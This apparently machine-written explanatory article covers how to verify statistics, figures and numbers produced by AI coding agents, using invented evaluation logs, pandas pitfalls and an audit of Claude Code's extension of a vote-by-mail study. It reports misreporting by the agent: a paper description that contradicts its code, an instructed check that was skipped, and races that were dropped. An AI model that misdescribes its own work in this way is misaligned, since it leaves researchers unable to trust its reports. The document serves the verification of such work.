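# Checking AI-generated statistical analyses, figures and reported numbers

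## How a number gets from an experiment log into a report

Checking an AI-generated analysis means establishing that a number, chart or written result follows from the data when a language model wrote some or all of the analysis code. Such checks were needed before language models, because researchers have always dropped rows and mistyped figures. But researchers used to write the averaging and plotting code themselves, and could notice blank rows as they worked. Now they often give the job to a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and revises it. The agent returns a finished figure and a paragraph describing it.

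By late 2026 the leading AI companies use AI agents for much of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Agent use grew between January and August in every phase of research that OpenAI tracked, including the analysis of experiments. OpenAI estimated that in October agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of delegated tasks also changed, so the rise could reflect stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude writes more than 80% of the code entering the production codebase, The Decoder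 reports. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That estimate rests partly on Claude's own ratings.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have particular reason to check AI-generated analyses. Much of their evidence measures how often a model deceives, refuses or gives way to pressure, and a few percentage points can decide whether a safety method looks worth using. The model that writes the analysis may also be the one being tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while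 two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Anyone who wants to build on the 97% has to trace it back through experiments that the agents ran. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that when OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update old research software, much of the labor similarly moved from writing code to verifying results.

### From 1,000 records to one sentence

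In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how often a language model keeps to a correct answer after a user insists on a wrong one. The test has 200 items (single questions or tasks), of which 150 are short factual questions and 50 concern a long document. The model picks its words partly at random, so the researcher repeats the whole test five times to see how much chance affects the result. Each complete pass through the test is called a run and has its own seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

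During a run the program writes a log, a file that ideally holds one record for each question and run. Five runs of 200 items should therefore leave 200 × 5 = 1,000 records. One record might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| run_id | nov12_b | Identifies the run |
| seed | 3 | Start of the random choices |
| model | model-A | System under test |
| item_id | 163 | Identifies the question |
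| item_type | long | Short question or long document |
| answer | 1912 | What the model finally answered |
| correct_answer | 1911 | What it should have answered |
| status | completed | "Timeout" if no answer arrived in time |
| score | 0 | 1 if the model kept the correct answer, otherwise 0 |

Run and item together identify a record, so each pairing should occur exactly once. When the model runs out of time, the program leaves the score blank, and the researcher has decided in advance to count such cases as failures. Suppose this happened 40 times, always on long documents, and the model succeeded in 600 of 750 attempts at short questions and 100 of 250 attempts at long ones. The correct overall result is then 700 out of 1,000, or 70.0%.

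The script first joins the five log files into one cleaned table, and it can lose records at this stage. Many data tools skip blank cells when they compute an average, and a script may also delete incomplete rows to tidy the table. Either way, the 40 timeouts are left out instead of counting as failures, and the model's result rises to 700 out of 960, or 72.9%.

The next step is averaging, where the script can group the results wrongly. It might compute the success rate for each type of item, 80% for short and 40% for long, and then average the two. The result is 60.0%, which gives 50 long items as much weight as 150 short ones. A researcher could choose equal weights on purpose, but here they are an error because the report will present the figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

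An error bar is a line drawn around an average to show how far chance could have moved it. Its length depends on the number of independent observations in the average. The table has 1,000 rows, so a script can easily use 1,000 as that number. But five answers to the same question tend to be similar, and another run would reveal little about how the model handles questions outside the test. In the extreme case, where the model gives the same answer to a question in every run, the correct number is 200 and the script's bar is too short by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The right formula depends on the design of the evaluation.

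The plotting script draws one bar for each type of item. The grouping function returns the types in alphabetical order, so the bar for long documents comes first, but the script labels the first bar "Short" and the second "Long". Both bars have the right height, yet the swapped labels make the model appear to do twice as well on long documents as on short questions, when the reverse is true.

Last, the language model writes, "Across five seeds, the model kept the correct answer in 71.0% of attempts." But 71.0% is the result of the first run alone, 142 out of 200. This error is a misattribution, meaning that the number exists in the files but describes a different result. Someone who searches the results folder for 71.0 will find it and may think the sentence is correct.

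All five are silent errors, meaning wrong results that come without a warning or failure message. Figures of 72.9%, 60.0% and 71.0% look as believable as 70.0%.

### Why a script that runs cleanly can still be wrong

A computer halts a script when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as reading a column that does not exist, but it raises no error if the script averages 960 scores instead of 1,000. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses the term "Structure Gap" for the mismatch between what a person asks for in ordinary language and the exact operations needed to answer. In the paper's example, a business analyst wants to find the region where active customers brought in the most revenue on average during the previous quarter, with trial accounts left out. A database query can return a region's name even if it adds up revenue instead of averaging it, or groups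 by sales office instead of by the customer's region. The accompanying explanation may describe trial accounts as excluded when the query included them. A model's description of its own script is therefore weak evidence of what the script does.

A faulty computation can still give a correct result. If the invented test had contained 100 short and 100 long items, averaging the two group averages would have given exactly the right overall rate. The mistake would have surfaced only after someone added more items of one type, perhaps months later, when everybody trusted the script. Dutta and Moharir treat a correct answer from an invalid computation as a failure, because the same computation may give a wrong answer when the data change.

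*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) traces the problem to a difference between software and science. An agent that writes software can test each version against a specification, and failed tests rule out wrong programs. An agent that analyzes a fixed dataset has no such test for its conclusion. It can keep changing which people it includes or what it adjusts for, and each change yields another plausible result.

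To demonstrate this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and restricted both to defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other for evidence of no relation. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nanomoles per liter of vitamin D, with a 95% range from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for every 1 nanomole per liter, with a range from −0.0050 to +0.0060. Per 10 nanomoles, that is +0.005, with a range from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first, so the two conflict less than their wording suggests. Both ran without trouble, and a reader who overlooked the change of unit would have misjudged how far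 apart they were.

Fa and Culjak's contrast does not fully hold for an evaluation log, because parts of the log do have a specification. The table must contain 1,000 rows, and every pairing of run and item must occur once. A researcher can make the script stop if either condition fails, and can test it on a small made-up log with a known answer. Such tests would catch the deleted timeouts, but they cannot determine whether a timeout should count as a failure or how many independent observations 1,000 rows represent.

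### Four kinds of check

A researcher who doubts the 70.0% can read the code, run it again, write new code for the same data, or rebuild the data from their source. The table applies each check to the invented evaluation. It adds one fault that occurs before the log is written, when a scoring program marks "nineteen eleven" as wrong because it accepts only "1911". The last column assumes the researcher runs the old script on the rebuilt data.

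| Error | Reading the code | Running it again | New code, same log | Rebuilding the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 timeouts dropped | If the reader knows how the tool treats blanks | No | Yes, if the new code handles blanks correctly | No |
| Wrong grouping | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 observations assumed behind the error bar | Yes, if the reader sees that answers to one item are related | No | Yes, unless the second author counts the same way | No |
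| Swapped labels on the plot | Yes | No | Yes, by comparing the new results with the chart | No |
| 71.0% copied from one run | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty scoring | Only in the scoring program | No | Only if the new code scores the answers afresh | Yes, if the researcher scores the answers afresh |

Reading the code is the only one of these checks that shows directly which operations the script performs. It works best when the reader has written down beforehand what those operations should be. A reader can still miss behavior that the code doesn't state explicitly. For example, a line that averages the score column looks right but doesn't show how it handles blanks. The reader also can't tell from the script what the log contains.

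Running the code again checks only whether this script, applied to this log, produces the number in the report. A rerun can expose a missing file, a step that someone performed by hand, or a figure that changed between the results file and the text. In the invented case, the script prints 70.0% but the sentence has 71.0%, so a rerun reveals the misattribution. But if the script itself is faulty, a rerun repeats the error. A script that drops the timeouts will print 72.9% every time. Dutta and Moharir therefore distinguish whether a computation can run, whether it gives the same result when repeated on the same data, and whether its operations match the request. A successful rerun supports the first two but provides no evidence for the third.

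Writing new code tests the operations in the original script if the programmer works from a description of the intended analysis and does not look at that script. New code run on the cleaned table, which is already missing 40 rows, will still produce 72.9%. Independent recomputation therefore starts from the earliest available data, here the log, and uses none of the original analysis code. If the two results differ, the researcher can compare row counts and intermediate averages to find the first step where they diverge. If they agree, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the two analyses were, since both may have relied on a tool that skips blanks.

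Rebuilding the data checks the steps that came before the log. For an AI evaluation, this can mean rescoring the model's saved answers or repeating the runs. For a study of public records, it means going back to the office that published them. This check can catch records that never reached the log, answers that a program scored wrongly, and runs that used the wrong model. A careful analysis script can't correct these errors, and Dutta and Moharir say that their criterion does not certify that the underlying data are complete. Rebuilding the data usually takes more work than any other check, though less in AI research than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun a model more easily than question a patient again.

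Repeating the runs also requires material that research teams often withhold. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. So for at least 11 of the 24, an outsider can read the code but lacks what is needed to reproduce the run behind a reported number. Even with the seed, a model hosted online by a company may answer differently the second time. The researcher then has to judge whether getting 69.2% instead of 70.0% indicates an error or is due to chance.

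## A voting study extended by Claude Code and rebuilt by hand

On January 3, 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, released a paper that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced with very little help. The agent had reproduced a 2020 study by Hall and three colleagues and extended it to the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. Hall asked Graham Straus, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, to carry out the same extension without AI. Straus and Hall (2026) compare the two versions in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* Hall worked on the original study, the extension and the audit, but Straus was new to the project and did the checking independently.

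### What the original study estimates

Under universal vote-by-mail, election offices send a ballot to every registered voter. *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share* (Thompson, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether this policy helps one party and whether it raises turnout, using data from California, Utah and Washington, whose 126 counties adopted it at different times.

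The study compares each county before and after adoption, then subtracts the change over the same elections in counties of the same state that had not adopted. Suppose the Democratic share of the vote rises by 3 percentage points in adopting counties and by 2 points in the others. The estimated effect is then 1 point. This method is known as difference-in-differences, and the study writes it as an equation of this form:

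Y = β × VBM + county effect + state-and-election effect + error

Y is the outcome in one county at one election, such as the Democratic share of votes for the two main parties. VBM equals 1 if the county has universal vote-by-mail at that election and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the state-and-election effect accounts for anything that affects a whole state in one election. β is the effect of the policy on Y, and a β of 0.01 is an increase of one percentage point.

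The method assumes that adopting counties would otherwise have moved in parallel with their neighbors. Thompson and colleagues had reason to doubt this for party results, because their model showed apparent effects in the elections before adoption that were nearly as large as the effect afterwards. This suggests that the adopting counties were already drifting toward the Democrats. They therefore estimated the equation above in three versions, first as written, then with a linear trend for each county, and then with a quadratic trend. The estimated Democratic gain in vote share fell from 2.8 points to 1.1 and then to 0.7, while the estimated rise in turnout stayed close to 2 points in all three.

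### How Claude Code produced the extension

Hall described the process in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*. The ordinary Claude chatbot read the 2020 paper with its public data and code, and wrote a long file of instructions. Claude Code then worked through the file one module at a time, testing each and reporting back, while Hall did little more than tell it to continue. The 2020 paper included the estimates that the first module should reproduce. There were no such estimates for the new elections, so a self-test there could show that the code ran and that its output looked plausible, but not that the data were complete.

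Hall reports in *The 100x Research Institution* (2026) that the whole extension took Claude Code under an hour and cost about $10. The essay puts the manual version at two full days for a very skilled graduate student, or about $1,040, so checking the work by hand costs roughly a hundred times as much as producing it with Claude Code.

The model was most likely Claude Opus 4.5. Hall told Grossmann that it was the first model to really succeed at such work, and the essay uses its prices. Anthropic released it in November 2025 (*November Inflection*, 2026), so the errors below come from a model that was a year old by the end of 2026. Hall also called the task a best case for an agent, because the agent could copy an existing design and use well-structured public data.

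### How Straus rebuilt it

Straus's work comes down to seven steps that other researchers can follow:

1. Reproduce the published estimates from the original dataset, using new code.
2. Collect the new data from their sources, without using the agent's files.
3. List which groups each dataset covers (here state, year and office) and explain every difference in the number of rows.
4. Compare the values in the rows that both datasets contain.
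5. Run the same models on the rebuilt data and compare the estimates.
6. Ask whether each variable still means what it meant in the original study. If another definition is defensible, run the models again with it.
7. Read the agent's code line by line and compare it with the text of the paper.

Straus read Claude's code only after writing his own, so Claude's programming choices could not influence the new analysis. The row count comes before the estimates because someone who has already seen two estimates agree has little reason to look for missing data.

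In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, Hall reports that Claude reproduced all 12 coefficients in the study's two main tables exactly. Claude had translated the original Stata code into Python, and Straus obtained the same values in R. Agreement across three languages is strong evidence that Claude's regression code does what the original code did, but it provides no evidence about how the dataset was built, because Claude and Straus both loaded the finished file and did not use the raw records.

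Claude and Straus both had 1,998 observations for Democratic vote share, but Straus read 1,881 in the published paper. He suspected that the counts differed because two statistics packages handle groups with a single observation differently. But the paper's May 2020 manuscript also gives 1,998, so the difference may be between the two versions of the paper. The manuscript also gives 0.028 for a coefficient that appears as 0.029 in the audit. Neither difference affects the conclusions, but whether the match is "exact" depends on which version of the paper a checker uses.

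For the new period, Straus worked out when each California county had adopted the policy, mostly from the counties' published election plans. Claude had the right first election for 29 of 30 counties. It recorded Imperial County as adopting in time for 2024, but the county didn't vote to adopt until July 2025. Straus had made the same mistake at first, because the state's website was unclear, and corrected it after reading a press release. Without that press release, the two datasets would have agreed on all 30 counties and both been wrong about Imperial, because people or agents working separately can still repeat an error from a shared source.

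### Counting rows before comparing estimates

In the races both datasets covered, Claude's figures for Democratic vote share and turnout each had a correlation above 0.999 with Straus's. A correlation near 1 means that counties with high values in one dataset also have high values in the other. These correlations use only the rows that both datasets contain, so they would have been just as high if Claude had collected half as many races.

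The row counts gave a different picture. For Democratic vote share, where each row is one county's result in one race, Claude had 2,376 observations and Straus had 2,609. The audit's list of races accounts for the whole difference:

| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| Claude's dataset | 2,376 |
| Utah: governor in 2020 and 2024, Senate in 2024 (3 × 29 counties) | + 87 |
| Washington: governor in 2020 and 2024, Senate in 2024 (3 × 39 counties) | + 117 |
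| California: 2021 vote on recalling the governor (58 counties) | + 58 |
| Utah: Senate in 2022, which only Claude included (29 counties) | − 29 |
| Straus's dataset | 2,609 |

The difference of 233 rows is the 262 that only Straus had minus the 29 that only Claude had. Claude's only clear errors were leaving out six races in Utah and Washington, or 204 rows, which Hall said its instructions had covered. The other two differences reflect choices. Straus added the recall election and counted votes for removing the governor as Republican. Claude kept the 2022 Senate race in Utah by counting Evan McMullin, an independent, as a Democrat, while Straus left that race out.

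The missing races had little effect on the results. Every county in Utah and Washington already had universal vote-by-mail by 2020, so later races there add little information about the effect of adopting it. Skipping races in California, where counties were still adopting it, would have affected the results more.

Claude changed the definition of turnout. Thompson and colleagues divided the number of ballots cast by the number of citizens of voting age. Claude replaced ballots cast with votes for president, which omits voters who left that contest blank. More importantly, Claude calculated no turnout for 2022, which had no presidential election, although it had collected the total votes and population figures for that year. Its turnout dataset grew from 1,240 observations to 1,492, an increase of 252. Anyone who expected three new elections could have divided 252 by the 126 counties and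 found only two.

The same arithmetic shows a probable gap in the audit. Straus's turnout dataset has 1,647 observations, 407 more than the original. Three elections in 126 counties would add 378 and the California recall another 58, for a total of 436. The shortfall of 29 equals the number of counties in Utah, so Straus seems to have dropped Utah's 2022 turnout along with its Senate race. The reason for dropping the race was a candidate's party label, which has no bearing on how many people voted.

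### How close the estimates came

The next table gives the effects that Straus and Hall report, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the data were drawn again. The last column uses a different definition of the policy.

| Outcome and model | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, same definition | Straus, all California counties from 2020 |
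|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, basic | 0.029 (0.011) | 0.024 (0.007) | 0.025 (0.007) | 0.027 (0.008) |
| With linear trends | 0.011 (0.004) | 0.006 (0.003) | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.009 (0.004) |
| With quadratic trends | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.009 (0.004) |
| Turnout, basic | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.026 (0.006) | 0.023 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |
| With linear trends | 0.022 (0.007) | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.015 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.007) |
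| With quadratic trends | 0.021 (0.008) | 0.021 (0.006) | 0.017 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |

Straus and Hall treat the effect on Democratic vote share, estimated with quadratic trends, as the main result. Claude reported 0.003 and Straus found 0.004. They also compare the effect on turnout in the basic model, where Claude reported 0.026 and Straus found 0.023. Both differences are small relative to the standard errors.

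The estimates agree less closely for turnout with linear trends, where Claude's is 2.0 points and Straus's is 1.5. Their vote-share estimates never differ by more than 0.1 points, so the larger disagreements all concern turnout, which Claude had redefined and for which it had lost a year of data. The turnout definition is the obvious explanation, but the audit can't confirm it because Straus changed the set of races, the turnout figures and the date for Imperial County all at once. Correcting Claude's dataset one item at a time and rerunning the models after each correction would have shown how much each error mattered and whether some errors canceled out.

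The audit's own comparison table also has a mistake in the stars that mark statistical significance. According to the legend, three stars mean a p-value below 0.01 (the p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero). Straus's estimate of 0.027 is more than three standard errors from zero, so it should have three stars, but it has two. The stars in his columns fit a stricter scale, on which two stars mean a p-value below 0.01. The mistake doesn't change the estimates, but anyone who compares stars across the table will think Straus's results are weaker than they are.

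### The definition that both versions shared

California introduced universal vote-by-mail through the Voter's Choice Act of 2016. According to Claremont McKenna College, counties could opt in, and those that did also set up countywide vote centers and more places to drop off ballots. Until 2018, a county had universal vote-by-mail only if it had adopted the Act, so the adoption date was an exact proxy for the policy.

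That changed in 2020, when the state responded to the pandemic by guaranteeing every voter a mail ballot, a rule it later made permanent. Every registered voter in California has received a mail ballot since the 2020 general election, according to *California's Ballot Tracking Service*. Claude still used the date of adoption, and so did Straus in the first version of his analysis. So for elections from 2020 on, both compared counties that had the Act's full package with counties that had only the mail-ballot part of it.

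Straus then reran the models, counting every California county as having the policy from 2020. With quadratic trends, the estimated effect on Democratic vote share rose to 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. That increase of 0.005 is five times the difference between Claude's estimate and Straus's first one. The definition also affects whether the 95% confidence interval (a range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value) includes zero. Claude's interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 points, and the interval under the new definition runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 points. A 0.9-point shift in vote share changes the margin between two parties by 1.8 points, enough to matter in a close race.

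Treating 0.009 as the corrected answer would be a mistake. Once every county in all three states has the policy, no county without it remains for comparison, so the model has to compare California counties that switched in 2020 with the five that had switched in 2018. The old definition is also defensible, because the reforms in the original study replaced traditional polling places as well as mailing out ballots. The choice of definition depends on whether a researcher wants to measure the effect of the mailed ballot alone or of the whole package.

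Comparing Claude's work with Straus's could not expose the problem, because both had taken the definition from the 2020 study. Straus found it by looking at state law. Hall thought Claude had followed its instructions correctly and that most research assistants would have done the same. He told Grossmann that an exceptional one would have delivered the data and pointed out that the new law made the instructions ambiguous.

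Claude skipped the first follow-up in its instructions, a comparison of the effect before and after 2018, which might have revealed a problem. Straus ran that comparison. He must have used adoption of the Act, because under the other definition every county would have the policy after 2018 and the model could not estimate a separate effect for those years. With linear trends, the effect on turnout was 2.3 points up to 2018 and 2.2 points lower afterwards, which leaves almost nothing. One would expect this if the comparison counties had begun to receive mail ballots too, though the pandemic could also have changed how the policy worked. For Democratic vote share with quadratic trends, the effect went from 0.9 points up to 2018 to −1.0 afterwards, so the single figure of 0.004 averages two periods with very different effects.

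### New analyses and missing records

Claude did its weakest work where it had no published analysis to copy. It grouped the California counties by the year they adopted the Act instead of comparing periods. For vote share, it used only presidential elections, which the original study had never singled out. It also dropped the county trends from this point on, although including them had cut the estimated Democratic gain by three quarters in the original study. A table of further checks mixed several kinds of test without explaining them, and one test left out the 2024 election although the instructions had suggested leaving out 2020. Straus and Hall found no glaring errors in the new analyses and thought them within the norm for political science, but they would have made different choices about data and models.

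Claude also added an event study, a chart of the estimated effect at each election before and after adoption. According to the paper, this analysis covers only California counties that eventually adopted the Act, but the code was written to include counties that never did, and its comments describe that as the aim. The analysis described in the paper would compare early adopters only with later ones, while the code also uses counties that may differ from every adopter in lasting ways. Straus could not establish exactly what Claude had done, and Claude had reached the final version only after further prompting from Hall. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the chart without exposing the false description, so someone has to read the description and the code together to find the mismatch.

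Hall asked several other AI models to check the extension carefully, but by early February none had found the missing races or the mistake about Imperial County, both of which Straus had already identified. Hall had deliberately given them only general instructions, and thought that asking them to check every county might work better.

The audit took longer because Claude had kept poor records of where its data came from and why it had made its choices. Straus and Hall partly blamed the instructions, which had not asked for such records in enough detail. Later accounts of the project still leave the data's origins unclear. Straus found that Claude had taken presidential results from a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, even though it was already using a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the 2022 Senate races. Hall later wrote that Claude had gathered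 county results from the election authorities of the three states. Both statements may be true of different files. A log listing each download's address, date and number of rows would show where each file came from. A second list could record decisions such as counting McMullin as a Democrat or measuring turnout by presidential votes, so that a checker would not have to reconstruct them from the code.

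## Rows lost, duplicated or excluded without an error message

The six races missing from Claude's voting dataset never entered it. A script can also lose or duplicate rows that it has already loaded. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes how this happened in a task from KramaBench, a benchmark of about 100 multi-step analyses of scientific data, and how a simple check caught the error. The task asks for the average Kp index, which measures disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The data come in three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements (one year's worth) and no header line naming the columns.

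The code used `read_csv`, a function from pandas, a Python library for working with tables. By default, this function treats the first line of a file as column names. If a file begins with the line `2004 1 0 27`, giving the year, day, hour and Kp index, the columns will be named "2004", "1", "0" and "27", and the table will be missing the first hour of data.

The next step merged the tables. A merge pairs rows that have the same value in a chosen column, called the key. If a value occurs four times in one table and five times in the other, the merge produces 4 × 5 = 20 rows for that value. According to the pandas documentation, a merge without a stated key uses every column name that the two tables share. Tables can share the name of a measurement column by accident, so the merge may use a column that repeats the same few values. In Khurana's case, the result was a well-formed table with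 260 times as many rows as it should have had, and Python raised no error.

Extra rows distort an average when some values are repeated more often than others. In an example from the documentation, two four-row tables each contain the key "foo" twice. The merged table has six rows, four of them for "foo", because each "foo" row in one table matches both "foo" rows in the other. This repetition raises the average of the first table's values from 2.75 to 2.83.

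### The check that caught the merge

Khurana's system runs newly written code on 10 rows, then on 100, then on 1,000 and finally on all the data. After each step a monitor compares the new table with the old one. The monitor applies fixed rules and uses no language model, so it can't repeat the coding model's misunderstanding. Three of its rules concern rows and missing values:

| Change in the table | Warning | Critical |
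|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% or more | 90% or more |
| Rows gained | 500% or more | No limit set |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points or more | No limit set |

At the 100-row stage, the monitor recorded the 260-fold growth and a 45-percentage-point rise in missing values in the key column. The system classified the failure as a merge error, and the model rewrote the step with proper column names and matching times. The corrected code passed on the next attempt, and the whole task took 106 seconds.

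The monitor responded to the merge. It would have missed the original mistake if the merge hadn't followed, because losing one hour out of 8,760 removes only about 0.01% of the data, far below the 30% limit. Khurana tuned the limits on 30 tasks so that they would not go off whenever a script legitimately filters or summarizes its data. A general limit has to be loose because it isn't based on how many rows a particular analysis should have. A researcher working on this task could have required exactly 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 rows.

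That total also suggests another possible cause for the alarm. The three complete files together have about 263 times as many rows as a 100-row sample, so code that ignored the sample and stacked the full files would have produced almost the same growth. Khurana attributes the growth to the merge, but a row count alone doesn't show which line of code is at fault. The intervention was justified in either case.

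### Seven common causes

The following examples use an invented evaluation in which an AI agent attempts 200 tasks. It succeeds at 120, fails at 60 and runs out of time on 20, which have blank scores in the log.

Merging is a frequent cause of lost rows as well as extra ones. By default, pandas performs an inner join, which keeps only rows that have a match in both tables:

```python
table = scores.merge(categories, on="task_id")
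```

If the list of categories lacks 6 of the 200 tasks, the new table has 194 rows. *Validating a merge*, a guide to pandas, points out that an inner join also throws away the evidence, since the unmatched rows are the ones a researcher would need to see. It recommends an outer join, which keeps everything, with two further options:

```python
table = scores.merge(categories, on="task_id", how="outer",
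                     validate="one_to_one", indicator=True)
print(table["_merge"].value_counts())
```

The `validate` option stops the script if a task occurs twice in either table. The `indicator` option adds a column that records whether each row came from one table or both. Blank keys need a separate check because pandas, unlike most database software, matches them with each other. If each table had ten rows without a task number, the merge would turn them into 100 rows.

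A script can also drop missing values while it computes an average:

```python
scores["success"].mean()             # 120 / 180 = 66.7%
scores["success"].fillna(0).mean()   # 120 / 200 = 60.0%
```

The first line skips the blank scores and the second counts them as failures.

The opposite mistake is to treat a missing value as a measurement. Scientific instruments often record a missing value as an impossible number such as 9999.99. If 99 readings average 400 and the script includes one such code, the average becomes 496. Khurana traced 18 failures on KramaBench to these codes and eliminated the failures by adding a cleaning step to the template the agents fill in.

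Blanks can also arise when a script converts text to numbers:

```python
seconds = pd.to_numeric(log["seconds"], errors="coerce")
```

The pandas function `to_numeric` normally stops with an error when it meets text it cannot convert. With `errors="coerce"`, it inserts a blank instead. If a log records durations in seconds and writes long ones with a comma, as in "1,200", the conversion blanks every duration of 1,000 seconds or more, and the average comes out too low. Comparing the number of blanks before and after the conversion would expose this.

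Python signals a failed instruction with an exception, which normally halts the program. A programmer can tell it to carry on:

```python
for line in log_file:
    try:
        rows.append(json.loads(line))
    except Exception:
        continue
```

This loop discards every record it cannot read. Skipping damaged lines may be reasonable, but the script should save each skipped line and report the total.

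A whole file can go missing in much the same way:

```python
files = glob.glob("results/run_*.csv")
table = pd.concat(pd.read_csv(f) for f in files)
```

The first line collects whatever files match the pattern. If someone saved one of five runs in another folder, the script averages the other four.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) reports a related failure in a personal-assistant system. One component looked for a file in three places, didn't find it, and switched to a mode without filtering for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. The automated tests passed because their folders had the same wrong layout that the programmer had assumed.

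Wei Wu documented 22 silent failures in this system, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. That figure doesn't measure how well the system's 4,286 automated tests worked, because Wei Wu counted only failures the tests had missed. Checks can also fail silently, and 67 of the checks in this system had been running empty commands for months. Wei Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each check responds. A researcher could test a data analysis the same way, by deleting one row from the log and seeing whether the script stops.

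The last cause is grouping:

```python
table.groupby("category")["success"].mean()
```

pandas leaves out rows whose category is blank unless the programmer adds `dropna=False`. In an example from the documentation, one of four rows has a blank key. That row contributes 4 to a column total of 12, so the group totals add up to only 8. This default can undo an earlier repair. If a researcher replaces the inner join with an outer one, the six tasks without a category stay in the table, but their category is blank and the grouping step removes them after all.

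### Choosing the denominator

In the invented evaluation, the agent succeeded at 120 of 200 tasks, or 60.0%. If the analysis drops the 20 timeouts, the success rate rises to 120 of 180, or 66.7%. Both calculations are correct, but the first covers all tasks and the second covers only those the agent finished in time. A slow agent can score well on the second measure by running out of time on the hardest tasks.

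Excluding timeouts instead of counting them as failures can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent succeeds at 120 of 200 tasks and times out on 20, while another succeeds at 124 of the same tasks and times out on 2. The second agent leads by 62.0% to 60.0% if timeouts count as failures, but trails by 62.6% to 66.7% if they are excluded.

Timeouts don't always belong in the denominator. If a server failed before the agent could start, the blank score is no evidence about the agent. The *Scoring Policy* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore distinguishes three outcomes in Inspect, its evaluation software. A scoring program can give a verdict, which counts in the denominator; raise an error, which leaves no score; or mark the attempt as unscored, which removes it from the average.

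The settings can still affect a result without this showing in the final percentage. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an evaluation stops at the first error by default but can be set to tolerate a chosen share of errors. With a limit of 10%, it stops only if more than 10% of the attempts have errors. If Inspect recorded the 20 timeouts as errors, they would make up exactly 10%, so the evaluation would finish and the average would cover only 180 tasks. Another option, described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, scores such attempts and keeps them in the average. Refusals, by contrast, count toward the average by default, usually as a zero. UK AISI notes that this zero is indistinguishable from a genuine failure unless the researcher has set the software to flag refusals.

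When nobody can establish what happened to the missing cases, a researcher can report a range. The rate is 60.0% if all 20 were failures and 70.0% if all were successes. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of an AI system called Praxa, uses this method for running times. The records contain 8,395 durations, and another 448 are missing. Of the recorded durations, 6,772 (80.67%) were five seconds or less. Including the missing durations in the total puts the share between 76.58% and 81.65%.

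Unlike a confidence interval, this range accounts only for the missing values and not for chance. The recorded share is close to the top of the range. Leaving out the missing durations amounts to assuming that about 81% of them were short too. If jobs that hang or crash are more likely to leave no duration, the true share is probably nearer the bottom.

### Patients at the edge of a cohort

A filter can also select the wrong people without leaving any blanks. Dutta and Moharir give the example of a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. The resulting table may look complete but describe a different group from the one in the report.

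In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a published study. The study followed 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Its data and code are public, so the researchers could compare each of Claude's results with a reference value.

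The study covered five stages of the work: proposing a research question, writing a statistical plan, preparing the data and selecting patients, running the analysis, and writing up the results. Claude worked in three modes: as an ordinary chatbot, as Claude Code, and as Cowork, the most autonomous. In each mode it received three kinds of prompt. One supplied only the data and asked for research questions, another gave the clinical aims and left Claude to write and carry out a plan, and the last supplied a finished plan. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen runs involved an analysis, and 17 of those produced results.

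For one outcome, the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a test chart, the reference analysis has 5,978 eyes. When Claude wrote its own plan, all six runs in chat and Claude Code had 5,794, and so did one of the three in Cowork. Wu and colleagues attribute the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality:

```python
eyes[eyes["value"] > cutoff]     # leaves out eyes exactly at the cutoff
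eyes[eyes["value"] >= cutoff]    # includes them
```

The 184 missing eyes were 3.1% of the cohort, so a monitor with Khurana's 30% limit would not have flagged the loss. The loss was not visible in the results either, because the estimated median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without those eyes.

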